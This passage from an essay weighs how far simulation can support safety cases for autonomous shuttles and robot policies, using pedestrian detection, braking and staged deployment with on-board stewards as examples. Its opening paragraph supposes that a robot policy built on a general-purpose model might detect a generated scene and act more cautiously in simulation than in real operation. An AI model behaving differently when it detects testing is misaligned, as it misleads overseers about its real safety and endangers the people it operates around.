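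This matters for robots because developers now build some robot policies on general-purpose models of this kind, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Such a policy could detect that a scene is not real if objects appear from nowhere in a generated video. If it then acted more cautiously, it would perform better in simulation than in real operation. The experiments by Heidari and colleagues did not involve robots, so they do not show that this happens. But a developer cannot rule it out by reading the code, as Contag and colleagues could with engine software, because a neural network contains no explicit rule to find.

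### How much weight simulation can carry

The strictest view is that simulation can only find faults. The TIGARS team came close to this view after its golf-cart tests, concluding that even when the results are as expected, "it is not clear if we can trust them". It still saw a role for simulation in safety cases if developers justify their confidence in it. The best argument for the strict view is that engineers can check a simulated failure on the real shuttle, but 30,000 passed simulations cannot reveal a problem with detecting a kind of pedestrian that the simulator always shows too clearly.

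Others accept simulated passes as evidence for limited claims, provided that physical tests support them. Op den Camp and de Gelder write that test results in a safety case have value only if the developer has validated the methods and tools, and they want physical tests to check and complement the simulations. Hungar's demand for clearly stated limits fits this view, as do the European approval rules. The best argument for it is that some parts of a vehicle are well understood. If a sound physical model of the shuttle's brakes matches careful measurements at several speeds between 1 and 15 km/h, nobody needs to test them at every speed in that range.

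A more ambitious view is that simulation can provide most of the evidence in a safety case if deployment is gradual and monitored. Waymo's practice comes closest, since it ran all its scored collision-avoidance tests in simulation and expanded its service in stages. But it also relied on road testing and hazard analysis. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described as "thoughtful" a proposal to use many kinds of simulation extensively, given that nobody can test every conceivable scenario. Supporters can argue that some uncertainty will remain however long a developer waits, and that a small, supervised service is the safest way to reduce it.

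Under all three views, simulated failures are useful. The views differ on how far a pass can support claims about cases that nobody has tested physically, and on how much of the remaining uncertainty the public should bear. The second difference can be quantified for the shuttle. Supporting the main claim from service alone would require about 3,000 encounters without a failure, which would take one shuttle 30 years, or a fleet of 30 on similar loops one year. But if the true failure rate were 1%, which the original tests barely rule out, that fleet would hit about 30 people in that year.

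Gradual deployment is therefore much easier to defend if somebody can intervene before a shuttle hits a pedestrian. A steward on board could stop the shuttle, and the developer could count each intervention as a possible failure. At a 1% failure rate, stewards across the fleet would probably have to intervene several times within the first few months. If the developer removed them before then, an error in the simulator's results could first show up as a collision with a pedestrian.

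The middle view is the best supported for the shuttle's braking, where a physical model and a few hundred paired tests can justify a claim about dry roads. It is harder to apply to detection because engineers have no comparable model to predict which pedestrians a neural network will miss. For detection, the developer would need either far more physical tests or a period of service with stewards.
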